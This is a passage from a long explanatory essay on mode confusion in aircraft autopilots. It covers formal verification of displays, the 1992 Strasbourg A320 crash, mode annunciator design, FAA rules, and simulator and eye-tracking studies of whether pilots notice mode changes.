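These later results are better evidence for the method than the first one. The original surprise was already known when Rushby wrote his model, but Leveson and Palmer had not reported the mismatch that their repair caused. They had warned, though, that the repair might conflict with other aims of the design.

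The last repair removes the mismatch only if the pilot knows that the button does nothing during ALT CAP, because in Rushby's program the button press has no effect on the pilot's belief either. The original mental model did not include ALT CAP. *Analyzing Mode Confusion via Model Checking* (Lüttgen and Carreno, 1999) describes a search of a small jet's flight guidance system for three likely sources of mode confusion: inputs that do nothing, like this button, controls whose effect depends on the system's state, and uncommanded mode changes. Such a search needs no assumptions about what the pilot believes, but it also picks out harmless cases, such as an automatic level-off that the crew wants and expects.

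Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that could reverse the pilot's belief at any moment. Mismatches then appeared in many places. He added a light that was on exactly when altitude capture was armed, and had the simulated pilot update its belief from the light before every action. The pilot's belief was then correct after every action, even if it had been wrong in between. However, the model assumed that the pilot never forgot to check the light, which cannot be expected of a real pilot.

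### A formal definition of mode confusion

Rushby's condition applies to one autopilot. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, proposed a definition for any system that shares control with a person. Their example was Rolland, a wheelchair that the rider and the software steer together. It has sonar sensors and a laser range finder.

They describe a system only by what its user can observe. A trace is a possible sequence of events, such as "the rider pushes the joystick, the chair moves". A failure, in their technical sense, is a trace together with events the system may refuse to perform next. A mode is everything the system may do or refuse from now on, as far as it matters for safety. If the chair is about to steer by 30 degrees in one state and by 35 in another, but avoids obstacles in the same way, both states belong to the same mode.

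Let P be the system's behaviour as the user perceives it, and M the user's mental model, both reduced to what matters for safety. There is no mode confusion if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(M) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(M)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The first part rules out events that the user thought impossible. The second rules out cases where the system fails to do something the user thought certain. If either part is false, there is mode confusion. This definition is broader than the everyday one, a wrong belief about the current mode, because it is met whenever some possible sequence of events could surprise the user later.

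For example, suppose that Rolland will not drive forward when a wall is less than 70 centimetres ahead. A rider who believes that pushing the joystick always moves the chair has mode confusion, because this mental model does not include the chair staying still. A rider who knows that the chair may or may not move does not have mode confusion, because either outcome fits what the rider expects.

The second qualification shows how this definition differs from the test of Degani and colleagues. A pilot who knows that turning the dial during capture may or may not cancel the level-off would not have mode confusion as Bredereke and Lankenau define it, but would fail the other test, which requires knowing which will happen. The stricter test is more useful for someone approaching an assigned altitude. Bredereke and Lankenau themselves recognise that a user who expects several behaviours has to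 keep all of them in mind until it becomes clear which one is correct, and that the number can become unmanageable.

The definition also separates three causes of mode confusion, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The user does not perceive an event | The chair's sensors detect a wall behind the rider, who cannot see it | Add a signal that the user can perceive |
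| The user's knowledge is wrong | The rider has never learned that the chair stops for walls | Provide a complete manual and a system simple enough to learn |
| The user leaves out something important when simplifying | The rider knows the rule but disregards it when concentrating on a danger | Mark clearly which facts matter for safety |

The first cause includes failures of attention, in which a person sees or hears a signal without taking it in. The authors made this point in reply to Hourizi and Johnson, who had argued that crashes blamed on mode confusion really come from insufficient perception. The third cause is close to what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

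### Generating the smallest adequate display

A display that showed every internal state of an autopilot would pass these tests, but nobody could read it in flight. Heymann and Degani therefore developed a procedure, called interface resolution, for finding the least information a display can show and still pass the tests. Degani and colleagues illustrate it with a machine that has four states and three buttons, α, β and γ. The operator may press any button that does not take the machine into state 4, which is dangerous.

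The procedure starts with the coarsest display that the task allows. Here it would have two indications, "safe" for states 1, 2 and 3, and "dangerous" for state 4. The next step is to check whether each button always has the same consequence while the display reads "safe". Button γ passes because it never leads to state 4. Buttons α and β fail because the operator may press only β of the two in state 1, and only α in states 2 and 3.

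The procedure must therefore split the "safe" group, separating state 1 from states 2 and 3. The operator can then tell from the display which buttons are allowed. The procedure stops here because separating state 2 from state 3 would give the operator nothing useful. The display needs only two different "safe" indications.

For the autopilot, the same reasoning starts from the groups the pilot has to tell apart, such as a climb with a limit and a climb without one. Vertical speed mode includes both kinds of climb, so it has to be split. During capture, the display also has to let the pilot tell which dial settings would keep the level-off. The procedure determines which distinctions a display must make, but not whether it should make them with a word, a colour or a mark on a scale.

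### What the tests assume

Degani and colleagues assume that the machine's behaviour is known and deterministic, so each event in a given state has exactly one result. The ambiguity arises because the operator cannot tell some states apart. An autopilot fits the assumption of known behaviour because engineers wrote its rules, whereas a neural network does not start from a list of states. Even for an autopilot, the analysis applies only to the rules in the model. Sister aircraft of the Embraer that flew from Cairns had a different software version, and each version would need its own analysis.

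A model checker also needs a finite and manageable number of states. Rushby's models had between 7 and 14 because he replaced altitudes and speeds with a few events. This allows sequences that could not happen in flight, such as arriving at an altitude before coming near it. The simplification can cause false alarms, which Rushby accepts because he is looking for faults and does not claim to prove that there are none. He says he does not know whether his rules match those of a real DC-9 or MD-88. Model checkers routinely handle tens of millions of states in hardware design, which suggests that they could handle much larger autopilot models, but these small examples do not demonstrate it.

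The choice of user model matters just as much. A model based on the manual represents a pilot who has understood and remembered all of it. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected automation behaviour. The share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% depending on the case. A display that is adequate for a pilot who knows the whole manual may therefore be inadequate for many real pilots. Analysts can repeat the test with other plausible user models, including faulty ones, but only with those they think of.

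The description of the operator's task must also be complete. Degani and colleagues required the pilot to know whether the aircraft would eventually level off at the altitude set on the dial. A display could meet this requirement without showing how soon the aircraft will level off, and the test would not reveal the omission.

A display can also pass all of these tests and still go unread. The crew that climbed to 28,500 feet had both the dial, set to 24,000, and the aircraft's altitude in front of them. For several minutes neither pilot compared the two, though doing so would have shown them that the autopilot was not going to level off.

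## How the active mode is displayed

Airline pilots learn the active mode mainly from the flight mode annunciator, a strip of short texts at the top of the primary flight display. This display, the screen in front of each pilot, also shows speed, altitude and the position of the nose and wings. The strip has several fields because the automation controls thrust, direction and height separately. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) describes the four fields on a Boeing 777. On a final approach, they might read as follows.

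| Field | Text | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Autothrottle | SPD | The autothrottle holds the selected speed |
| Roll | LOC | The aircraft follows the radio beam along the runway's centre line |
| Pitch | G/S | The aircraft follows the radio beam that marks the descent path |
| Status | A/P | The autopilot is flying; FLT DIR would mean that the pilot steers by hand, guided by the flight director |

A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to Boeing researchers quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). The annunciator shows armed modes as well as active ones. In a common layout, the active modes are in green on the first line and the armed modes are in white on the second. A pilot approaching the runway beam sees the heading mode in green and LOC in white below it. When the aircraft reaches the beam, LOC moves up, turns green and replaces the heading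 mode.

A brief highlight marks a mode change. Boeing's displays draw a green box around the new text. On the equipment that Garmin's *Flight Director Modes* describes, the new text appears in inverse green and black for ten seconds. A pilot who looks at the strip after the highlight has gone sees ordinary green text, and has to remember the previous text to know that it has changed. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing's research found that pilots miss 30 to 40 percent of the highlighted changes.

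### What the control panel shows

The buttons, knobs and number windows on the mode control panel show what the pilot has selected. This usually matches what the aircraft is doing, but a selected mode may still be armed, or may never have engaged.

Victor Riley, a human factors consultant, suggests in an article for Aviation Today that the autopilot selector may have shown a mode that was not active on the Korean Airlines Boeing 747 that Soviet fighters shot down in 1983. The crew had followed a fixed heading from Alaska and should then have switched the autopilot to inertial navigation, which would have steered the aircraft along its planned track. They may have forgotten to switch, or they may have selected inertial navigation without it taking over, because it did so only when the aircraft came within 7.5 miles of the track, and this aircraft never did. In that case, the selector was set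 to inertial navigation while the aircraft kept to its old heading.

A control panel can show the active mode if its lights depend on what the system is doing. Garmin's mode keys, for example, light up only when their mode is active. If a panel shows only the selection, the pilot has to compare it with the primary flight display. The Flight Safety Foundation recommends this comparison for the selected altitude, which appears in both places.

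### Two modes that look alike

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain 10.5 nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The official account is the French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993).

The crew intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The Commission equates 100 feet a minute with slightly more than 0.3 degrees at normal approach speed, so the descent was about three times as steep as intended. The aircraft hit the mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began.

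The A320's control panel had one window and one knob for both angle and rate targets. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the US Federal Aviation Administration, a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33". A label showed which mode applied, but the digits were three times as large.

The layout of the controls also made it easy to forget the mode. To start a descent at a chosen angle, the pilot had to press a mode button in the middle of the panel, then turn a knob on the right to that angle and pull it. Turning and pulling the knob was a single movement, and it made the aircraft descend whether or not the pilot had pressed the button first. The Commission argues that people under time pressure drop the steps that seem to contribute least to the result, which here would be pressing the mode button. An identical, unlabelled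 button next to the knob displayed the altitude in metres, so a pilot could also press the wrong one.

The Commission thought the crew had probably confused the two modes but could not prove it. The crew may instead have set a wrong value, or the panel may have malfunctioned, though the Commission thought a malfunction very unlikely. It also could not show that the panel's design caused the error, but it found that pilots often made this type of error in A320 training and that some continued to make it in service. The Air Inter crew had little experience of the aircraft (162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot), and the airline's pilots rarely needed the angle mode.

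Whatever started the steep descent, the pilots were talking about their lateral position and did not notice it in time. Twenty-eight seconds before the impact, the captain extended the airbrakes because the speed was rising, but he did not ask why. Airbus taught pilots to enter a command on the panel and check it on the primary flight display. In *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface*, the Commission therefore asked for the target value to appear on that display too. It also asked for an unambiguous number on the panel, and the A320 now displays a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300".

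The Commission's criticism applied to all new airliners of the time. Their annunciators used small text that a pilot had to look at directly and then decode, so a crew that only glanced at it could mistake the mode. Riley gives the example of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, where similar annunciations could stand for very different flight paths. NASA-funded researchers counted 289 rules for changes between the MD-11's vertical modes, and the training material covered fewer than half of them.

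Maps can have the same problem. A navigation display may put either north or the aircraft's direction of travel at the top. Riley reports that confusion between the two may have contributed to a crash in Nepal, in which the crew of a Thai Airways Airbus A310 turned north towards the mountains when they meant to fly south. The investigators asked for a more obvious indication of the map's mode.

### A light that shows the command

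The relief valve light at Three Mile Island showed whether the valve had power. Power opened the valve, so the light normally matched the valve's position, but it could not show that the valve had stuck.

| Power | Valve | Light |
|---|---|---|
| On | Open | Lit |
| Off | Closed | Dark |
| Off | Stuck open | Dark |

A sensor on the valve itself would have distinguished the last two cases. A mode button that lights up when the pilot presses it has the same flaw, since the light stays on even if the mode does not engage. The most useful display shows both the command and the result, because a difference between them reveals the fault. On Manawanui, the thrusters' actual angles differed in this way from the angles the officer ordered.

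### Signals that disappear

On the MD-88 that climbed through 5,000 feet, the only sign that the climb no longer had a limit was a blank window. Riley describes a similar problem on the MD-80 family when it entered service. When pilots adjusted the rate of climb to smooth a level-off, the selected altitude disappeared from its window, and a number of aircraft then overshot their altitudes. Riley's account is simpler than Rushby's. He writes that the vertical speed mode does not level off at a selected altitude, whereas in the simulator flight Rushby analysed, it would have done so as long as altitude capture was armed.

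An empty window is easy to miss because nothing in it attracts the eye. It also doesn't show why it changed, and the captain of the MD-88 mistook the cause. A pilot can interpret the blank only by remembering that the window used to show an altitude. Pilots would not have to rely on memory if the display replaced the altitude with text such as "no limit".

### Information in several places

A pilot may have to combine several correct annunciations to answer a simple question, such as whether the automation is controlling the airspeed. Li and colleagues describe what this requires on a Boeing 777.

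1. Read the autothrottle field. If it shows SPD, the autothrottle is controlling the speed.
2. If it shows HOLD or THR, the autothrottle is engaged but is not controlling the speed.
3. In that case, read the pitch field. In some modes, including flight level change, the aircraft controls its speed by raising or lowering the nose.
4. If one of these modes is active, check the status field to see whether the autopilot is engaged.

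On Asiana flight 214, a pilot who stopped after the third step could have concluded that the automation was still controlling the speed, although the autopilot was off.

### Experiments with other displays

Li and colleagues tested a display that makes these steps unnecessary by putting a green border around the speed, altitude or heading when the automation is controlling it. Twenty people watched a video of a Boeing 777's displays during an approach to Gatwick, once with the borders and once without. They had to call out every 10-knot change in speed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change on the annunciator, which changed unexpectedly at five points.

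With the borders, participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes, compared with 3.5 on the normal display. They also rated the task as less mentally demanding (51 versus 58), and each look at the display was about 17 percent shorter. The paper gives a *p*-value of 0.023 for the callouts, but its other figures imply a much smaller one, so the evidence for a difference is stronger than reported.

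The experiment provides less clear evidence about airline flying. The participants' flying experience ranged from 40 hours, a beginner's total, to 11,000. They watched a recording instead of flying, and they knew they had to report mode changes. The researchers measured whether participants noticed that a text had changed, not whether they understood it. The borders also share a weakness with the MD-88's blank window, because a border disappears when the automation stops controlling the speed, and the pilot has to notice that it is missing.

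Another approach is to move the annunciator. In *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes*, Li, White and colleagues (2016) used an eye tracker in a Boeing 747 simulator to compare the usual position with one on the glareshield, the ledge below the windscreen where the mode control panel is. The 19 participants included private pilots and aerospace engineers as well as professional pilots. Their looks were shorter and their pupils smaller with the new position, which the researchers interpret as better awareness and lower workload. These measures are indirect, because a short look can mean that the text is easy to read or that the person did not read it properly.

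Some designers want to replace the modes themselves. Riley led a project at Honeywell in which pilots typed commands that resembled air traffic control clearances, such as an instruction to cross a certain point above 23,000 feet. Ten pilots planned and changed routes with this system and with a modern graphical one. All finished in about half the time with the typed commands, and one could not complete the task on the graphical system. This result, which comes from the system's own designer, concerns how quickly pilots can program a route and does not show whether they would notice an uncommanded mode change.

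### What the rules require

FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) required any autopilot that could be coupled to navigation equipment to indicate its current mode, and the position of a selector switch did not count. European authorities imposed a similar condition for the A320 that also covered armed modes. The Air Inter aircraft therefore met a rule on mode display, but the rule did not require two modes to look different.

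A revised rule followed in 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it addresses vulnerabilities in flight guidance systems and removes significant differences between US and European standards. It applies to new designs and significant changes to existing ones, so older aircraft can keep their displays. The version in force in June 2026, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, requires manufacturers to minimise crew errors and confusion about the system's behaviour. The aircraft must indicate the current mode, "including any armed modes, transitions, and reversions". Switch position is still not an acceptable way to indicate the mode.

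The rule treats the loss of automation more strictly than a change of mode. When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a warning that they can both see and hear. When the autothrottle disengages, each must receive a caution, a less urgent alert. Read literally, these requirements would not cover the change to HOLD on the Asiana flight, because an autothrottle in HOLD is still engaged.

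The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) describes one acceptable way to comply with the rule. The FAA still lists this advisory circular as active, with a second set of changes. The 2014 text recommends showing active and armed modes in different positions and colours, and using a box or flashing for about ten seconds when an armed mode becomes active. The pilot should also be able to see when a mode fails to engage or arm.

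Several of the circular's recommendations match faults that Degani and Rushby found by formal analysis. It recommends a separate annunciation for altitude capture because the same pilot action can have a different effect while that mode is active. It also recommends that the display make clear what the system will do when a pilot selects a climb and then sets an altitude below the aircraft. More generally, it recommends that mode information be detailed enough for pilots to determine unambiguously the consequences of their interaction with the system. This is close to the formal test for an adequate display, though the circular does not prescribe such a test.

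The circular's advice on controls also draws on past errors. Pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs, and have set wrong values on a single control that served several targets, as the A320's knob did. The circular also warns against controls that are easy to operate by accident. Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain whose first officer was cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold into climb. The crew noticed only when an altitude alert sounded, with the aircraft 250 feet too high.

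### More signals or fewer modes

According to the circular, an annunciation alone may not be enough for a crew to notice a mode change, especially when busy. The circular recommends that manufacturers consider what would happen if the crew missed the change and add an alert if necessary. For example, if the autopilot drops out of approach mode but stays engaged, the crew should get an audible or visual alert. Riley describes an MD-82 in China on which the autopilot disconnected during an approach and then reconnected in vertical speed mode. The aircraft kept descending at 800 feet a minute until it crashed short of the runway.

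Under the circular, ordinary mode changes should trigger sounds only in special cases. In a study by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, continuous sounds kept people informed about one task but interfered with their other tasks. Li and colleagues cite this study and warn that their own green borders could similarly distract pilots from less conspicuous information. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, by Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), recommends spreading signals over different senses so that they do not mask one another. This advice comes from a review of 120 articles and comments by designers, so it is a reasonable starting point, but each new combination of signals still needs testing with its intended users.

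Too many false alarms can also lead people to do without a useful warning system. The Air Inter aircraft had no ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground. Early versions had given many false alarms in French trials, in which Air Inter crews took part, and France did not make the system compulsory. According to the FAA's case study, by 1992 the airline had begun buying equipment for its A320s but not installing it. About 95 percent of the aircraft covered by the international standard already had such a system.

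The alternative is to have fewer modes to display. Without a separate angle mode, the crew at Strasbourg could not have confused an angle with a rate. But the angle mode is useful on an approach with a fixed slope. A descent at 3.3 degrees requires about 880 feet a minute at a ground speed of 150 knots and about 700 at 120 knots, so a pilot who uses vertical speed has to keep adjusting the rate as the aircraft slows. Air Inter's pilots rarely flew such approaches on autopilot, so they gained little from the extra mode but still had to keep track of it.

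Boeing researchers proposed a system with only seven modes for all phases of flight. Its annunciations describe what the aircraft is doing, in words such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". These are easier to understand than "V/S", but "CLIMB" alone would not tell a pilot whether the climb has a limit, so the panel also displays the active target and the next one from the flight plan. Riley still describes five kinds of descent in the design, including "normal", "passenger comfort" and "emergency". If the aircraft behaves differently in each, the pilot has to know which one is active, whether or not Boeing counts them as modes.

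## What pilots notice about modes

A pilot who misses a mode change may not have looked at the annunciation, or may have looked without understanding it. Researchers have tried to separate these causes in flight simulators, first by questioning pilots and later by tracking their eyes.

The question about aborting a take-off at 40 knots came from an experiment by Sarter and Woods. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, and an observer recorded what the pilot did and said. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around problems they had found earlier by surveying pilots about the automation and watching others in training. In quiet moments, they also asked the pilots about events there was no time to simulate.

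Fourteen of the pilots had flown the 737-300 in regular service and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of automation. The other six were finishing their training on the 737-300 and had no hours in such aircraft.

### Routine tasks and unusual ones

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or programming a holding pattern. More than 14 had difficulty with seven other tasks.

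| Task | Answers from the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a take-off at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Predict the two main annunciations during take-off | 5 named both, 12 named one and 3 named neither |
| Say when the go-around mode becomes available | 5 knew the altitude; 8 knew only that it depends on altitude |
| Leave the approach mode after it has captured both beams | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
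| Say how the system controls speed in a programmed descent | 9 knew for a descent along a computed path, 8 for a descent at a set speed |

When the researchers asked the 16 pilots directly whether they would disconnect the autothrottle, three realised they had forgotten to. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the levers back by hand, just in case. One of the four who had answered correctly thought of the step as standard procedure and did not know what would happen if they skipped it. Six pilots wrongly thought that pressing the approach mode button again would turn the mode off.

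During the final approach, the observer switched off the simulated radio beam that marks the descent path. The beam's indicator and the steering bars then disappeared from the display in front of the pilot. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. When asked what the loss of the beam meant, 54 percent answered correctly. That percentage fits 7 pilots out of 13 but no whole number out of 20, so some pilots were probably not asked.

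These figures do not measure how often pilots make such errors on ordinary flights, because Sarter and Woods chose situations that would expose gaps in knowledge. The pilots also described the aborted take-off without performing it. In a real cockpit, some would have felt the levers push forward and reacted, but they would have had little time to work out why the levers were moving.

### What experience improved

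Experience made a large difference only in the first three tasks in the table below. It also helped pilots remember to engage a mode after entering a new target.

| Difficulty | Pilots in training (of 6) | Experienced pilots (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Using the lateral navigation mode to follow a radio bearing away from a beacon | 6 | 7 |
| Saying what the system does if the selected rate of climb is too high | 6 | 5 |
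| Programming a temporary descent to avoid traffic | 5 | 0 |
| Forgetting at least once to engage a mode after entering a target | 5 | 2 |
| Engaging the approach mode without first selecting a lower altitude | 3 | 5 |

The experienced pilots were much better at tasks that come up often in service, but not much better at aborting a take-off or leaving the approach mode, which a pilot may go years without having to do. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots get by with a few well-practised methods and so seldom discover what they don't know. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant said. The displays also give pilots little feedback for correcting a wrong mental model. The later survey, in which 202 pilots explained automation surprises, is consistent with this, since the quality of their answers was unrelated to their experience with flying or automation.

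In Sarter and Woods' data, the pilots in training chose different levels of automation for different tasks, which contradicts the paper's further conclusion that they tended to use the highest level regardless of the situation. All six chose a simple mode on the control panel for a climb at low altitude. Five did so for an unplanned descent from 29,000 feet, which 11 of the 14 experienced pilots preferred to program through the computer. The trainees chose the more automated method only for following the radio bearing, where five of them used it, compared with one experienced pilot.

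### Where pilots look

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk on Boeing's research, leaves open whether monitoring breaks down because pilots look in the wrong places or because they don't know what to expect. In a study published in 2007, Mumaw, Sarter and the psychologist Christopher Wickens investigated this with 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots from two US airlines, half captains and half first officers. Each pilot flew for an hour in a simulator, from San Francisco to Los Angeles, while a device tracked their eyes. The researchers then tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

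Pilots looked at the mode annunciations only 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the primary flight display and 25 percent for the navigation display, according to Sarter's 2024 review for the FAA, *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*. An average glance at an annunciation lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

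Looking at the annunciations 2.5 percent of the time amounts to 90 seconds an hour, or about 225 glances of 0.4 seconds each, one every 16 seconds. In a NASA study of approaches, the pilot monitoring looked at them every 4.1 seconds on average and the pilot flying every 9.5 seconds. Pilots in these simulators looked often enough to notice most mode changes fairly soon, provided they took in what they saw.

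### Looking without noticing

Once during the climb and twice during the descent, the researchers in the 2007 experiment replaced an annunciation with one that did not belong in that phase of flight, while the aircraft flew as before. Each time, between 10 and 12 of the pilots looked at the false annunciation. Sarter reports that only one pilot, early in the descent, noticed that it was wrong.

This test was hard on the pilots in that the aircraft's behaviour did not change. The aircraft was still doing what the pilot wanted, so a pilot who checked its speed and altitude would have found nothing wrong.

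Another event in the same flight avoids this objection because the mode really changed. When the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation went into VNAV ALT, a mode that holds the current altitude, so the aircraft would not begin its programmed descent at the planned point unless a pilot intervened. Mumaw and Billman report the results in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*.

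| What the pilot did before the planned descent | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Made sure that the right mode was active | 4 |
| Looked at "VNAV ALT" but did not change the mode | 9 |
| Neither changed the mode nor, apparently, looked at the annunciation | 7 |

Many of those who had not corrected the mode were surprised when the aircraft stayed level, and did not understand why. More conspicuous text might have helped the seven of them who did not look at the annunciation, but the other nine had looked at it, though they may not have taken it in.

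Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why a person can look at something without becoming aware of it. Pilots' minds wander, and a pilot may be listening to a complicated radio message while facing a display. People also overlook what they do not expect. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half of the viewers told to follow part of the action in a video failed to see a "gorilla" walk through the scene. A pilot may also read the mode correctly without knowing what it implies. The eye tracker cannot distinguish between these cases.

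Eye tracking can underestimate what pilots know, because they notice some changes in their peripheral vision. Mumaw and Billman therefore regard the correct control action as the best evidence that a pilot is aware of the mode. To respond correctly to VNAV ALT, a pilot had to see the mode, understand it and realise what it would do at the descent point.

Their published abstract adds that pilots usually look at an indication with a strong expectation of what they will see. This makes reading quick, and it should help a pilot notice a wrong value if the expectation is specific. A pilot who expects only "some VNAV mode" would find nothing odd in VNAV ALT. In a small study by Diez and colleagues, described in Sarter's review, experimenters interrupted a simulated flight and asked five pilots to recall their instruments. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed well, but they often knew that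 a mode was engaged without being able to name it.

### Keeping track by other means

Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker take a more favourable view of crews who pay little attention to the annunciator, arguing that they can stay aware of what the automation is doing by other means. Their experiment, published in 2006, recorded both pilots' eye movements during simulated Boeing 737 flights from Amsterdam to London. Pilots commanded 247 of the 418 mode changes, and the automation made the other 171. Sarter reports that pilots checked 47 percent of the changes within ten seconds and another 13 percent within twenty, and never looked at the remaining 40 percent. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had changed the mode.

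The 40 percent appears to be an average over individual pilots. The pilot flying checked 56 percent of the changes and missed 44 percent, while the pilot monitoring checked 65 percent and missed 35 percent. The two miss rates average just under 40 percent. The share of changes that both pilots missed can be at most 35 percent, and would be only about 15 percent (0.44 × 0.35) if each pilot had looked independently of the other.

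But pilots in the same cockpit may not look independently. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews with the autopilot on and off. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying spent far less time looking at the attitude instrument (47.8 seconds on average, down from 212.8) and more looking at the navigation instrument. The pilot monitoring shifted attention in the same direction instead of covering what the pilot flying was neglecting. Jarvis did not measure attention to modes specifically, but if the same thing happens with mode annunciations, both pilots miss more than 15 percent of them.

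Pilots have good reason to watch speed and altitude first, since these show what the aircraft is doing. If an autopilot fails to level off, pilots can see this on the altimeter even if nobody has read the annunciation. This works when the aircraft's behaviour changes soon after the mode does and leaves time for a correction. Otherwise, a crew that relies on the aircraft's behaviour will discover the mode late. In VNAV ALT, the aircraft flew as it should until the descent point. On Asiana flight 214, the airspeed fell only after the autothrottle had stopped controlling it, when the aircraft was already low.

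### What mode awareness explains

Sarter and Woods conclude that the underlying reason for the pilots' difficulties "seems to be a lack of mode awareness". This explanation is open to the objection that it is circular, because the pilots' failures to predict the annunciations and to leave the approach mode are both the evidence for the lack of awareness and the difficulties it is supposed to explain. Dekker and Erik Hollnagel have criticised the use of such concepts as explanations. When an accident report gives "loss of mode awareness" as a cause, this may likewise only restate that the crew did not know the mode.

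Sarter and Woods trace the lack of mode awareness to poor feedback from the displays and gaps in the pilots' mental models. Researchers can measure those gaps separately, as they did with the knowledge test after the 2007 flight. If a pilot looked at VNAV ALT, did nothing, and later could not explain the mode, missing knowledge is an explanation for the inaction. If the pilot could explain it, the problem lay in using that knowledge during the flight.

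Researchers also disagree about whether the problem lies in one pilot's head. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts two approaches to automation surprises. One is a "normative" model of individual cognition, which compares what a pilot knew and did with what that pilot should have known and done. The other describes sensemaking, in which people keep revising their understanding of a situation as new evidence comes in, and that understanding is distributed across the two pilots, their displays and their paperwork. *Models of Automation Surprise* (de Boer and Dekker) compares both models with pilots' experiences in a field survey and reports a good fit for the sensemaking model.

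A good fit for one model does not refute the experimental findings. In the 2007 study, nine pilots looked at a mode and did not act on it, however one describes their thinking. The two camps also overlap. Woods helped develop the idea that people and machines form a joint cognitive system, and Sarter and Woods attribute the problems to how pilots and automation work together. The practical difference is that, after a surprise, an investigator who uses the normative model will look for the pilot's mistake, while one who studies sensemaking will ask why the crew's view of the situation seemed reasonable at the time.

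### How often modes cause trouble

Accident statistics give only a rough idea of how often pilots lose track of modes. Sarter cites a 1994 NTSB statement that inadequate monitoring was behind more than 80 percent of accidents. The same year, the International Civil Aviation Organization reviewed 24 accidents in which crews flew an aircraft into terrain, and concluded that half of the crews had not monitored properly. Both figures cover all monitoring, including of speed and terrain, so neither is the share of accidents that involved a mode. In 1996, an FAA team listed poor awareness of autoflight modes among the deficiencies that incidents were revealing too often. In 2013, a working group of US industry and regulators again raised concerns about monitoring.

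The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government body, examined 18 events in which crews lost awareness of the aircraft's state. Mumaw and Billman report that in every event, the crew's attention had moved away from managing the flight path before they lost awareness. Other factors included poor understanding of the automation, fatigue or other impairment, ineffective alerts and the airline's safety culture. Because the team selected events in which crews had lost awareness, its findings help to explain such events but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

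Surveys come closer to everyday flying. De Boer and Hurts surveyed a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise* and found that pilots experienced about three automation surprises a year each, rarely with serious consequences. According to the survey's fuller abstract, fewer than 10 percent of the cases reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. If those cases are typical, a surprise puts a pilot's aircraft in such a state less than once in three years. An airline with 1,000 pilots would still have around 3,000 surprises a year, up to 300 of them leading to undesired states.

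These numbers include surprises that have little to do with modes. Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, analysed reports to NASA's incident reporting system and found cases in which the automation raised an alert, moved the controls unexpectedly or disconnected. But surveys also miss any mode confusion that pilots never discover. For example, a pilot who looked at a false annunciation in the 2007 study without noticing anything wrong would not have reported a surprise. Sarter and Woods suspect that pilots also under-report trouble because they overestimate how well they understand the system.

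### Training

Training is the obvious remedy for pilots who look at a mode and don't understand it. According to Mumaw, courses for pilots moving to highly automated aircraft taught how to operate the modes but said too little about why each one exists and when to use it. Airlines expected pilots to learn the rest on the job, without a teacher and with little feedback on what the system was doing. Boeing was preparing material for the 757 and 767 that would explain each mode's purpose, best uses and pitfalls. In 2000, a test of whether it improved pilots' performance was still to come.

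Three of the pilots Sarter and Woods tested knew the take-off modes but failed to apply that knowledge to the aborted take-off, so explaining the modes would probably not have helped them. The researchers recommend realistic practice and training that continues after pilots have gained experience. Their results support continued training, since years of routine flying had not filled the gaps.

*Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, by Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, describes a more recent experiment that tested a one-hour lesson on monitoring. The lesson taught pilots to keep asking questions about the aircraft's situation and to look for the answers. Nineteen first officers each monitored four simulated Boeing 737 flights, two before the lesson and two after. The captain was secretly working with the researchers and made deliberate errors, such as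 selecting a wrong mode or asking for the flaps too early.

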